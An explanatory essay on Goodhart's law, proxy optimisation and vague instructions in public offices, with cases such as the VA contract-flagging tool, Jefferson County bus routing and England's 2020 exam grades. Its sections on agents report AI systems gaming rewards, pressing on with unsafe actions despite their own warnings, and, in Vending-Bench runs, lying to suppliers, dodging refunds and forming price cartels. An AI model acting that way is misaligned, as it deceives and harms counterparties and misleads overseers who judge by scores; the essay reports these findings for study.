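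Nobody can tell in advance which kind of error a new system will make. Kwa and colleagues examined two *reward models*, which score the outputs of language models, and found results mostly consistent with light tails. They also suspect that the assumption of independence fails in practice. An office can still compare the top scores on its own list. If the winning plan scores 22 and the runners-up score 5, someone should check the arithmetic before the office adopts the plan.

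### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, one of which is selection error. Suppose a ministry oversees 200 benefits offices and uses weekly decisions per caseworker as a proxy for good service.

The ministry first picks last year's five fastest offices as models for the others. Some of them are well run, and others had easy claims that year. As a group, they will probably be slower next year even if they are run the same way. This is a *regressional* failure. Anyone who selects for an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the simplest kind of failure and impossible to avoid.

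Next, the ministry notices that each caseworker decides 10 to 20 claims a week and that, within this range, faster offices also make fewer mistakes. It sets a target of 60. In a 40-hour week, that leaves 40 minutes for a decision that takes two hours, so caseworkers stop opening payslips. This is an *extremal* failure, in which optimisation moves beyond the range where the old relationship holds. The relationship may have been curved all along and only looked straight within the observed range, or a different process may take over beyond some point. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal failures as harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because behaviour changes sharply as the system is scaled up. Similarly, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), strong optimisation pushes language models towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data,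 where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

The ministry then buys software that writes the decision letters. Speed and accuracy had gone together because experienced caseworkers are good at both. Now every office decides more claims but is no more accurate, so a high figure no longer shows which offices have experienced staff. Manheim and Garrabrant call a failure *causal* when the regulator's own action breaks the link between measure and goal. The 400 closures in the benefits office are mainly a causal failure, because the office lowered its count without deciding claims.

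Finally, the ministry pays a bonus for each decision, and managers begin splitting one household's claim into three. This failure is *adversarial*, because people are manipulating the measure for their own ends. The standard example, which may be a legend, is that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

An office that recognises the kind of failure can choose a suitable response. Discounting the scores of the top five offices allows for luck, but it won't stop anyone from splitting claims. The ministry would have to count households to prevent that. The ministry could have avoided the extremal failure by keeping its target near 20 and raising it in small steps. The letter-writing software needed a trial in a few offices that checked accuracy as well as speed. A single measure can fail in several of these ways at once, so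 one response may not be enough.

### How much search is too much

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), researchers optimised language models against a learned score and used a separate "gold" score to represent true quality. Kwa and colleagues cite this work as evidence that true performance begins to fall once a model moves too far from its starting point. The experimenters warned that their models were too weak to manipulate the score deliberately, so the results did not cover adversarial failures. That is a good reason not to apply the results to today's far more capable systems.

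*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the turning point more precisely for systems that generate several answers and pick the one with the best score. It proves that, under mild conditions, as selection gets stronger, true quality either keeps rising, keeps falling, or rises to a single peak and then falls. The paper calls this peak the hacking threshold. An office could apply this result by checking the true quality of a few winning plans as it widens its search, and stopping when that quality clearly begins to fall.

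In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's computations with one type of error, true value appeared to rise, fall and then rise again, though they have doubts about how reliable the numbers are. Even if the numbers are right, an office that stopped at the first decline would only miss a later gain.

Researchers are also revising the assumption of independent errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines different strengths of the effect without it, which brings the theory closer to offices where the software scores the worst plans least accurately. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already described a worst case in which the largest errors occur among the worst options and optimising the measure makes the outcome worse without limit.

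*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a limited set of measures must under-invest in the qualities those measures omit. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give conditions under which a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective that rewards outcomes causes a catastrophe, unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting the system's capability by the right amount produces valuable results.

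Their argument is about superintelligent systems that know their environment thoroughly. No benefits office has such a system, but the argument also applies to an ordinary upgrade. An office that buys better planning software and keeps its old objective puts more pressure on everything the objective leaves out, even if the old software never caused any trouble.

### Holding the search back

The most direct remedy is a *hard limit* on something the objective does not mention. A very strict limit prevents harm by preventing any change. On the content platform, requiring diversity and well-being to stay at 7 keeps the value at 16, because the budget has no slack. If the rule lets them fall to 6, the value reaches 19.5. A limit of 5 gives the full 20, and a limit of 4 gives 19.7. A roughly right limit therefore gives nearly all of the benefit.

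Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that any gain in a proxy is a real gain if the proxy correctly values the attributes it includes and the system holds all the others constant. But an attribute is usually left out because nobody in the office thought of it or could measure it, and then the office can't tell the system to hold it constant.

Limits can also fail when software enforces them. Suppose a search produces 10,000 plans, half of which break a limit, and an automatic check misses 1 per cent of those. Fifty bad plans will get through alongside 5,000 good ones. If breaking the limit makes a plan score well, the winner will probably be one of the fifty. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-$N$ Inference-time Scaling* (2026) analyses this problem in language models, where errors in the safety check determine which answers are eligible and errors in the score determine which of those wins.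 A person should therefore check the winning plan against the limit, since a strong search tends to find gaps in the automatic check.

An *impact penalty* does not require anyone to name the attributes at risk. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) to deduct points from a system according to how much the world differs from what it would have been without the system. The size of the deduction is hard to get right. Suppose the content system loses points for every unit by which any of the four attributes moves, up or down. At 0.1 points per unit, the system still goes too far, and the value ends at 15.6, lower than where it began. At 0.5 it stops at (5, 5, 5, 5), the best possible state, and at 0.875 or above it does nothing.

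A general penalty also applies equally to good and bad changes. In a benefits office, paying an eligible family changes its income as much as wrongly cutting it off would, so a penalty on changes in household income discourages both. To measure the system's impact, the office must also decide what would have happened without it. If the backlog would have grown, a system that keeps everything as it is today has had a good impact.

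*Quantilisation*, which Taylor proposed in 2016, weakens the search itself. The office starts with a set of plans from a source it trusts, such as plans of the kind its own staff would write. It scores them, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random. No plan's chance of being chosen rises by more than a factor of 1/q compared with a random pick from the whole set. For any kind of harm that is never less than zero, this gives a bound:

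expected harm under quantilisation ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of a random pick

Suppose 3 plans out of 1,000 would be disastrous for reasons the score doesn't capture. A plan picked at random has a 0.3 per cent chance of being one of them. A plan picked at random from the 100 highest-scoring has at most a 3 per cent chance, even if all three are in that group. Choosing the highest-scoring plan would guarantee a disaster if that plan were one of the three. Cross and colleagues see results like theirs as a reason to prefer designs of this type to training alone.

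Picking at random from the top tenth lowers the expected gain. With the bell-curve errors described earlier, a plan chosen this way is worth about 1.2, compared with 1.8 for the best of 100. The protection also depends entirely on the starting set, and there is none if nearly every plan in it clears the backlog by closing files. The risk also accumulates. An office that ran a 3 per cent risk of disaster every week would have about an 80 per cent chance of at least one within a year. Finally, the method requires the manager to accept the plan she draws, because redrawing until she gets one she likes is optimising again.

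The last remedy is to revise the proxy at intervals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that the designer include in the proxy whichever attributes would currently add the most value per unit of resource. At (1, 1, 7, 7) those are revenue and engagement. Near (5, 5, 5, 5) all four attributes are about equally worth improving, so the designer stops the system.

They prove that each round of revision improves the outcome if the designer can see the true state of the world, the system moves slowly compared with the time between revisions, and it never gives up an unmentioned attribute without gaining something for the proxy. If a system may destroy things for almost no gain, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once. They also show that, under both sets of assumptions, combining revision with a freeze on all unmentioned attributes eventually leads to the best possible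 state.

Seeing the true state is the hardest of these conditions for an office to meet. If claimants take a month to reapply after a wrongful closure, a benefits office that revises its objective every week is using figures that don't yet include the past month's wrongful closures.

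## Writing the goal as an instruction to a language model

The proxies in those proofs are formulas, and a formula measures only what is written into it. Offices can now state a goal in an ordinary sentence and give it to a *language model*, a system trained on an enormous amount of text to produce text. The model fills the gaps in the sentence from its training and from any documents that come with the request, which often helps. A model asked to "reduce the backlog" may propose a plan that protects eligible claimants, even though the director never mentioned them, because so much of its training text treats cutting them off as wrong.

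But the director can't see which gaps the model has filled, or how. If she asks it to flag every claim without a payslip, and it takes her literally, it will flag a woman who sent a letter from her employer instead, which the office would have accepted. If she asks for tidier files, and it interprets that broadly, it may delete duplicate letters, including the one that proves when somebody appealed. And if she asks which claims the office can close, her wording hints at the answer she would like, so the model may find more of them than it would if she asked a neutral question.

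### The Veterans Affairs contract review

In February 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs about 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, said it had 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, joined the review on 17 March from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk then ran. Lavingia, who had no experience in health care or government, finished the first version of an AI tool for sorting the contracts on his second day. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, later obtained the code and showed it to half a dozen experts in AI and procurement, who all called it flawed.

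The tool read each contract twice. An OpenAI model first extracted details such as the contract's number and total value. It then decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel. GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025) describes how the prompt ranked contracts by their distance from the patient. Bedside nurses were at level 0 and so not munchable. Level 1 included consultants whose work the VA could not take in-house. Contracts "multiple layers removed" from veterans' care were munchable, as were diversity programmes.

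The model received only the first 10,000 characters of the document, about 2,500 words, on both passes. Lavingia told ProPublica that he had to use an older model for which the VA already had a contract. The tool valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. In some cases it had picked up an irrelevant number from the page, and in others it had an outdated version of the contract. The correct values were in public databases, so finding them didn't require a language model.

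The prompt's wording caused a different kind of error. It told the model to spare "direct patient care" but did not define "core medical/benefits" or a "necessary consultant". A later passage gave more detail about patient care but still left the model to judge which equipment was "critical" and which prices were reasonable. ProPublica found that nearly every justification for a flag used some form of the phrase "direct patient care".

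Several contracts for internet service at VA offices ended up on the list because the model classed a connection as infrastructure, far removed from clinical care. That is a fair literal reading, but a hospital can't treat patients for long without a network. In another case, the first pass returned "not found" for every detail of a contract, and the model then treated it as administrative support and marked it munchable. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients and which the contract described as critical safety devices. The model had no way to answer that it couldn't tell, so it marked the contract for cancellation by default.

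Corrections to the prompt made this worse. ProPublica found that the only clarifications prompted by past errors dealt with cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. Nobody had added a line to protect the internet service. Lavingia said one section of the prompt probably dated from a session in which a DOGE colleague complained that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough.

Lavingia replied that he never meant anyone to act on the list without checking it. He told ProPublica that he gave it to VA employees with the munchable contracts at the top. He said that VA staff later corrected the wrong values and that no contract ended "without human review". The department's press secretary said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times, and that the VA would not cancel services to veterans, or work it couldn't do itself, without a contingency plan.

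Outsiders know little about that vetting. Employees told reporters that they could not see who made the final decisions. One recalled having only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited each justification to 255 characters, but both concern reviews that predate Lavingia's tool. They show how DOGE had worked with the VA and are only indirect evidence of how anyone vetted his list.

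The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and the VA says it cancelled nearly 600 contracts in total. ProPublica confirmed that at least two dozen of the flagged contracts were cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used in cancer research and one to help measure and improve nursing care. That is about 1 per cent of the flagged contracts, but the true number may be higher. ProPublica reported that two senators who asked the VA's inspector general to investigate said the one list of cancellations the department had shared was "riddled with errors". The VA may also have cancelled some of the two dozen for reasons other than the tool's flag. The case is therefore strong evidence that a vague instruction produces bad flags, but much weaker evidence of how many of those flags led to bad decisions.

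A newer model could read all the contracts in full and would probably get most of their values right, but somebody would still have to tell it whether an internet connection counts as patient care.

### How well models fill the gaps

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet requirements that their prompts leave out. For three tasks, they collected 60 requirements that a developer might reasonably have, such as reminding a traveller about visas or putting a summary at the top. Each prompt stated only ten of the twenty requirements for its task. In 41.1 per cent of cases, the model met an omitted requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. But on average, leaving a requirement out lowered accuracy by 22.6 per cent.

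When requirements were left unstated, the models reliably met 70.7 per cent of those about format but 22.9 per cent of those that apply only under certain conditions. This is a problem for public offices, because many of their most important rules are conditional. The rule "Never close a file if we lost the document ourselves", for example, matters in only a few cases, and nothing in a typical file would suggest it.

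Even if a model meets an unstated requirement, its next version may not. When a developer released a new version of a model, accuracy fell by more than 20 per cent on 5.9 per cent of unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. An office that tests its prompt and later accepts the supplier's upgrade can lose a behaviour it did not know it relied on.

Stating every requirement is not a complete solution either, because models can follow each one less reliably when a prompt contains many. Yang and colleagues found that models met a requirement 98.7 per cent of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements together, the average fell to 85.0 per cent for GPT-4o, or about three missed requirements in a typical answer.

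Those models are now old, and newer ones seem better at following a full set of instructions. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as *agents*, which carry out a task through a series of actions with software tools. They took 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions or writing a sales report, and removed one kind of information at a time or made it vague. Across 20,160 runs, they checked separately whether the agent had finished the work and whether it had followed the rules of the original task. The table shows the results for complete instructions and for those with something missing.

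| What the instruction lacked | Finished the work | Kept to the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which data source to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Limits on what the agent may do | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

With complete instructions, the agents almost always kept to the rules. When the goal was missing, most runs failed to finish, which somebody would notice. When the limits were missing, the agents finished as often as they did with complete instructions, but every finished run broke a rule. An office that looks only at finished work would see no difference between the first and last rows of the table.

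Huang and colleagues scored the agents on rules that the instructions no longer mentioned, and deliberately included tools that broke those rules, so the figure of 4.7 per cent does not measure disobedience. It does show that the agents' good conduct in these tasks depended almost entirely on somebody writing the rule down. Vague limits were less damaging than missing ones, and agents given vague limits kept to the rules in 46.6 per cent of runs.

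The ranking of models also changed. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna did best with complete instructions, but came fourth and fifth out of five on average when something was missing or ambiguous. A supplier's demonstration with a carefully written prompt may therefore be weak evidence of how the product will handle an ordinary manager's request.

Gaps in an instruction can also produce work that looks sound. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied research agents, which search for documents and write long reports with citations. To learn what people leave out, it compared the first and last versions of 203 questions that three junior researchers had put to such an agent. In 176 cases the last version contained something new. Of the first versions in those cases, 45 per cent lacked limits such as a period or place, 37 per cent lacked a precise term, and 33 per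 cent lacked a preference about the answer.

The researchers then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing tests. The agents' reports met the original need less well, but their citations supported the claims about as often as before. The agents' searches drew less on the user's words and more on what the models had learned in training. For instance, a manager who asks how to shorten waiting times without naming a country might receive a well-sourced report about offices under different laws. A reviewer who checked only the citations would miss the mismatch.

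### Pressing on with a bad instruction

In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested whether computer-use agents stop when given instructions that should make a careful person stop. These agents operate a desktop by reading the screen, clicking and typing. The paper uses the term *blind goal-directedness* for a tendency to pursue the user's goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context.

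Their test has 90 tasks, 30 for each of three kinds of problem. In some, a harmless request becomes harmful because of what a file contains. For example, the agent is asked to post a document's text as a comment, and the text is a death threat. Other tasks are ambiguous. In one, a user asks the agent to run the script that tidies a folder, but the folder holds two scripts. Agents often choose by name without opening either, which deletes all the files. The remaining tasks are contradictory or impossible, such as protecting confidential files by giving everyone permission to read and change them.

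On average, the nine models showed blind goal-directedness in 80.8 per cent of tasks and fully carried out the undesired action in 41.3 per cent. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate of blind goal-directedness, at 63.3 per cent, while GPT-5 had 85.5 per cent. The smallest models did less damage, mainly because they weren't capable enough to finish. These rates are weak evidence of how often such failures happen in ordinary work, since the researchers refined the tasks through trial runs until they reliably produced the behaviour.

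When the prompt told the agent to pause before each step and consider whether to proceed, the rate fell from 63.3 to 21.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and from 84.4 to 44.4 per cent for GPT-4.1. But some agents wrote the right warning and then ignored it. In one run, o4-mini wrote that the requested file permissions were insecure, named a safer setting, and used the insecure one anyway. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that a 20,000-gigabyte partition was unrealistic on a 54-gigabyte disk, but continued because the user had asked for it. A reviewer who reads only an agent's reasoning could see such a warning and wrongly assume that the agent had acted on it.

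The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones still have trouble staying within bounds. The agents that Huang and colleagues tested in 2026 broke a rule in more than half of their runs when the limits were ambiguous.

### Asking instead of guessing

A new clerk given an unclear instruction would probably ask about it, and people leave enough unsaid to make asking worthwhile. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) mentions an experiment in which annotators had to convey a complete instruction through a chat window and did so only 34 per cent of the time.

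*LHAW* (2026) provides a test of whether agents ask for missing information. It removes information from long tasks, lets the agent question a simulated user who has the original instruction, and measures how much each question improves the result. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) ran three models through 100 sessions each on similarly incomplete office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43 per cent of the way through its actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50 per cent of the way through. That may be fine for a draft report, but it is late if the agent has already sent letters.

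The software around a model also affects how often it asks for clarification. Huang and colleagues ran each model in four different *harnesses*, programs that supply the model with context and run its tools. Agents asked for clarification on roughly one in ten incomplete tasks in three of the harnesses, and on about one in four in the fourth.

They also estimated how much the questions would have helped if each had restored the full instruction. The share of runs that finished the work within the rules would have risen from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2 per cent when the limits were missing. An agent can easily see that it has no goal and ask for one, but it has no sign that a rule is missing, so clarifying questions help least with the omissions that do the most hidden damage.

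Telling a model to ask when unsure may not work. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models prompted this way either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They instead propose training the model with two rewards. The first depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, so a vague question earns little. The second encourages the model to ask when the query is ambiguous and to answer when it is clear. An office that buys a finished product can't retrain it, but it can find out before signing the contract how often the product asks questions and what it asks about.

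### Simulated businesses told to make money

An instruction can state a goal clearly without saying how to reach it. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, tests this with a simulated vending machine. The original *Vending-Bench* (2025) tested whether models could stay coherent over a long series of simple tasks. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version, in which an agent runs the machine for a simulated year and faces dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over five runs. The instruction tells the agent to do whatever it takes to maximise that balance.

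According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, ahead of Gemini 3 with $5,478 and GPT-5.2 with $3,591. It earned part of that by avoiding refunds and coordinating prices with competitors. Both tactics raise the balance, and the score does not penalize either one.

Later Anthropic models have varied in how much they deceive and collude. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 formed fewer price cartels than its predecessors and had largely given up their deceptive tactics, but also made less money. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* described a return to the old behaviour. Claude Fable 5 told a supplier about a cheaper rival offer that didn't exist, and it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could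 dictate his prices. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

Claude Opus 5 then set a record in July, with a mean balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* links this record to invented supplier bids, broken agreements with rivals and ignored complaints. TechFeed, a Japanese site, reports that the record came from runs in which Opus 5 operated alone, while the misconduct occurred in a competition between models. GPT-5.6 Sol won that competition with about $7,400, and Opus 5 came second with about $7,000. If TechFeed is right, the results don't show that cheating produced the record.

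One could reasonably object that "whatever it takes" comes close to permission, and that a model that treats the simulation as a game may bluff as a poker player does. TechRepublic also cautions that a simulation does not prove how the model would behave in a live business. But a manager who tells a purchasing tool to get the lowest possible price is giving a similar instruction, and she can't tell from her monthly figures whether a saving was honest or depended on a lie to a supplier. An organization that chose between Opus 4.8 and its predecessor on final balance alone would have picked the one that behaved worse. This resembles the omitted payoff bias that Kleinberg and colleagues describe.

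### Writing and testing the instruction

A few days' work would probably have caught most of the errors in the VA prompt. That work starts with identifying the words that two competent colleagues might apply differently, such as "direct patient care" in that prompt. A usable definition refers to consequences that somebody can check. A hospital might count a service as patient care if stopping it would, within 30 days, delay treatment, make it less safe or leave it unrecorded. Under that definition, both the internet connection and the ceiling lifts are patient care.

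The instruction should then give examples from both sides of the line, as close to it as possible. A bedside nurse and a diversity seminar help the model very little, because nobody would confuse them. Contracts for cleaning an operating theatre and a staff car park are more useful, especially with a sentence on why the hospital must keep the first and could do without the second. Using examples from only one side can lead the model to look for more of the same.

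Yang and colleagues' results show that making a prompt longer has a drawback, so the most important things should go in first. Huang and colleagues advise users to begin with what the agent may do and which data it may use. Yang and colleagues suggest keeping a full list of requirements and testing all of them, but putting in the prompt only those that the model doesn't already meet by default. Firm limits should be in the prompt even if the model already meets them, since a default can disappear with the next upgrade.

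The instruction should also allow the model to answer "cannot tell", and require that answer when a field is empty or a page is missing. A person should read those files. The office should track how often the answer appears. If it appears for 60 per cent of contracts, the definition is too vague or the documents contain too little information. If it never appears in 5,000 contracts, the model is probably giving answers that the documents don't support.

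Before anyone uses the output, the office should run the instruction on cases whose answers it already knows. People who understand the work should decide these cases independently, and they should include rare ones, because models are worst at guessing conditional rules. Preparing test cases takes time. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) needed more than 1,000 hours of expert effort for 300 test tasks, and its two annotators initially agreed on 93.67 per cent of them. An office's cases should be quicker to prepare, since the files already exist. Where the experts disagree, the office should clarify the definition before it attributes any errors to the model.

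The office should set aside some of the cases while it adjusts the wording, or it will end up with a prompt that suits only the cases it has seen. Even if the model makes no errors on 100 randomly chosen cases, its true error rate could be as high as about 3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Over 76,000 contracts, that would be nearly 2,300 mistakes.

Finally, the office has to count both the contracts it needs that the model flags as unnecessary and the unnecessary ones the model misses. Suppose the office tests a prompt on 1,000 contracts, 100 of which it could do without.

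| | First version | "More aggressive" version |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded contracts flagged, out of 100 | 60 | 90 |
| Unneeded contracts missed | 40 | 10 |
| Needed contracts wrongly flagged, out of 900 | 40 | 270 |
| Total errors | 80 | 280 |

A team that counts only missed savings will see its errors fall from 40 to 10 and conclude that the results have improved, even though the list has grown from 100 contracts to 360 and three-quarters of the flags are wrong. The two kinds of error may not be equally serious, so the office should decide in advance how many missed savings it would accept to avoid cancelling one ceiling-lift contract. It should count both kinds of error again on the same cases whenever someone edits the prompt or the supplier changes the model.

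## Testing a recommended plan before adopting it

An office can check a list of flagged contracts one at a time because each flag is right or wrong by itself. A timetable or staffing plan is harder to test because its parts depend on one another and on what people do once it starts, so it can score better than every alternative and still fail on its first day.

One reason is that the score rests on assumptions about how long a journey takes, how many staff turn up and how people behave. The software treats these assumptions as facts, so if they are wrong, it finds the best plan for conditions that don't exist. The other reason is that optimisation removes *slack*, the spare time, staff or equipment that absorbs errors. If the objective is to use fewer buses, a spare bus only worsens the score, because the calculation assumes that nothing will go wrong.

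Suppose a planner schedules bus runs so tightly that a run that starts on time still finishes late on half of all mornings. A bus that makes three runs in a row carries any delay into the next run, but it can't carry over time gained, because the driver has to wait at each stop until the children are due. If the three runs vary independently, the bus reaches all three schools on time on only one morning in eight. Ten spare minutes per run might prevent most of the lateness, but a planner trying to use fewer buses would remove those minutes first.

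### Jefferson County's school buses

Kentucky's largest school district, Jefferson County Public Schools in Louisville, didn't have enough bus drivers. PBS reports that thousands of children missed lessons in 2022–23 because some drivers had to make double and triple runs. The district hired AlphaRoute, a Boston company that promised to use AI to design a better plan. According to Louisville Public Media (2023), the plan would get more than 60,000 children to and from school with 550 drivers. The district had ended the previous school year with 731 routes.

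The new routes began on 9 August 2023, the first day of school. *A District's Bus 'Disaster' Highlights a Nationwide Driver Shortage* (Blad, 2023) reports that the last child got home at 10 p.m. and that the district cancelled six days of classes.

The district then commissioned an audit, Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*. It found that the district had introduced new school choices, new start times and new routes all at once. Staff had expected since November 2022 to start the year with about 550 drivers, but the routes AlphaRoute delivered in July needed 567 buses, so the plan was short of drivers even if nobody was ill.

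The audit also traced some of the assumptions behind the routes. AlphaRoute had asked the district how many seconds a bus needs at each stop and for each child who boards. The district answered "60?" and "10?", but AlphaRoute's later notes give 30 and 5 seconds. The district wanted buses to arrive 15 to 20 minutes before the bell, but the notes give 5 minutes.

These changes matter more than they seem to because delays add up from one run to the next. On a run with 12 stops and 50 children, the district's figures allow about 20 minutes for stopping and boarding, and AlphaRoute's allow about 10. Suppose the district's figures are right, and a bus makes three such runs with no gap between them. If AlphaRoute's plan schedules the bus to arrive 5 minutes before each bell, it will reach the three schools 5, 15 and 25 minutes after the bell. If the plan schedules it to arrive 20 minutes before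 each bell, it will be late only to the third school, by 10 minutes.

Satellite tracking from the first morning fits this pattern. Buses were late in 45 per cent of recorded arrivals at schools that started at 7:40, 74 per cent at those that started at 8:40 and 82 per cent at those that started at 9:40. Prismatic Services warns that some of the recorded lateness may be false, because the district had not set up the tracking software properly. Still, the question marks suggest that the person who filled in the form didn't know the right loading times, which someone could have measured with a stopwatch in a week.

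The planners also made at least one error that overstated ridership. They counted every child entitled to a seat, about 62,700, although the state's figures for the previous year show only about 50,000 riding each day. Better data might have freed some buses.

AlphaRoute and the auditors disagree about who is to blame for the rest. District staff had added about 5,000 stops to the routes without properly allowing for the extra time. Prismatic Services says that many of these stops repaired gaps in AlphaRoute's work, including two schools that it had mostly left out and about 1,500 children without a stop. The auditors' estimates of the stops needed for these repairs add up to 5,018, close to the actual increase of 5,026, but the auditors knew the actual figure when they made the estimates.

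AlphaRoute's chief executive, John Hanlon, told Louisville Public Media (2024) that the company had built complete routes for every school and that fewer than 100 children lacked a stop. He said AlphaRoute had delivered a full plan in May, and that the district then asked for another based on data it didn't send until mid-June. He accused Prismatic Services of being a competitor, which its founder appeared to deny. District managers accepted nearly all the audit's recommendations, according to Louisville Public Media's *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit* (2024).

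On either account, drivers received the final timetable too late for a proper test. They had no more practice time than in an ordinary year, although the routes were new and the route sheets had grown from about 12 pages to more than 30. The district had planned to begin with a few schools in August 2022, which would have served as a pilot, but it dropped that plan and changed everything in 2023.

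Several days before school began, the district's leaders also had a report listing more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late. One group of school staff pointed out that some of their buses were not due until more than an hour after lessons ended. The audit summarises the central office's answer as "let's see what happens on the first day of school."

The following year the district designed its own routes. WHAS11 reports that it froze them from 22 July to 8 August and paid drivers to practise, and WDRB describes drivers making each stop at its scheduled minute and suggesting changes. The district also restored some slack, with 560 drivers for 510 routes according to PBS. Much of this slack came from ending bus service to most of its magnet and traditional schools, which take children from a wide area, so the burden fell on families at those schools.

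### England's exam grades in 2020

Errors in a statistical model can be harder to see than a failed bus plan, because the model's results can look normal for the country as a whole and still be badly wrong for individual people.

On 18 March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the pandemic. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), by England's exam regulator, Ofqual, explains that each student would instead receive the grade they would most likely have achieved. Ofqual asked schools to submit a grade for each student in every subject and a ranking of the students within each grade. Teachers tend to predict generous grades, and Ofqual wanted a grade from 2020 to be worth as much as one from 2019.

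For A levels, the exams that decide university places, Ofqual's model used teachers' rankings of students in larger classes but made little use of the teachers' grades. It took the grades that each school's students had earned in the subject over the previous three years, adjusted them for differences between the old and new students' results in earlier exams, and assigned the resulting grades in rank order. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades because the statistics were too unreliable for so few students.

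Suppose that, in a school's chemistry classes over those three years, 10 per cent of students earned an A, 30 per cent a B, 40 per cent a C and 20 per cent a D. A new class of 20 would receive two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds. If five of the students would have earned an A in the exam, three of them will receive a lower grade however good their own chemistry work is, unless the adjustment for earlier results captures the improvement.

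When Ofqual published the A-level results on 13 August, the model had lowered about 39 per cent of the grades that schools had submitted.

Ofqual had tested the model's accuracy beforehand by using data from earlier years to predict the 2019 grades and comparing the predictions with the real grades. But teachers had not ranked their students in 2019, so the test took its rankings from the actual exam results. Even with this unrealistic advantage, the model gave a large minority of students the wrong grade. Any method would produce some disagreement, since two examiners may mark the same paper differently. But a moderate error rate in each subject is a serious risk for a student who needs three particular grades to get into university.

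Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) reports that the size of the adjustments was similar across socio-economic groups. Better-off students had larger adjustments at the top grades, and poorer students had larger ones at lower grades. This is evidence against the simplest complaint, that the model marked down poor students across the board. It is little evidence of how the model treated a brilliant student at a school with weak past results.

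While the plans were still being developed, people warned in correspondence published by Schools Week (2021) that the method would judge students on their schools' earlier results and hurt schools that were improving. Ofqual could have confirmed this without a large sample, by taking one improving school and asking what its best student would have to do to receive the top grade.

After four days of protests, the government and Ofqual agreed to give students the higher of the school's grade and the model's. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) covers these final grades. They could make the change that quickly because the schools' grades already existed. The change sacrificed the aim of steady standards, because the new rule could raise a grade but never lower one.

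### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam did far more testing than Jefferson County. Its system, Smart Check, scored new welfare applications and flagged some for investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, an employee checked each flagged application. That check mattered because investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes.

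Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the most detailed account of such a test. Amsterdam chose a type of model that people can inspect, gave it 15 pieces of information about each applicant, and left out nationality and gender. It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff reinvestigated the flagged ones with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly selected than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

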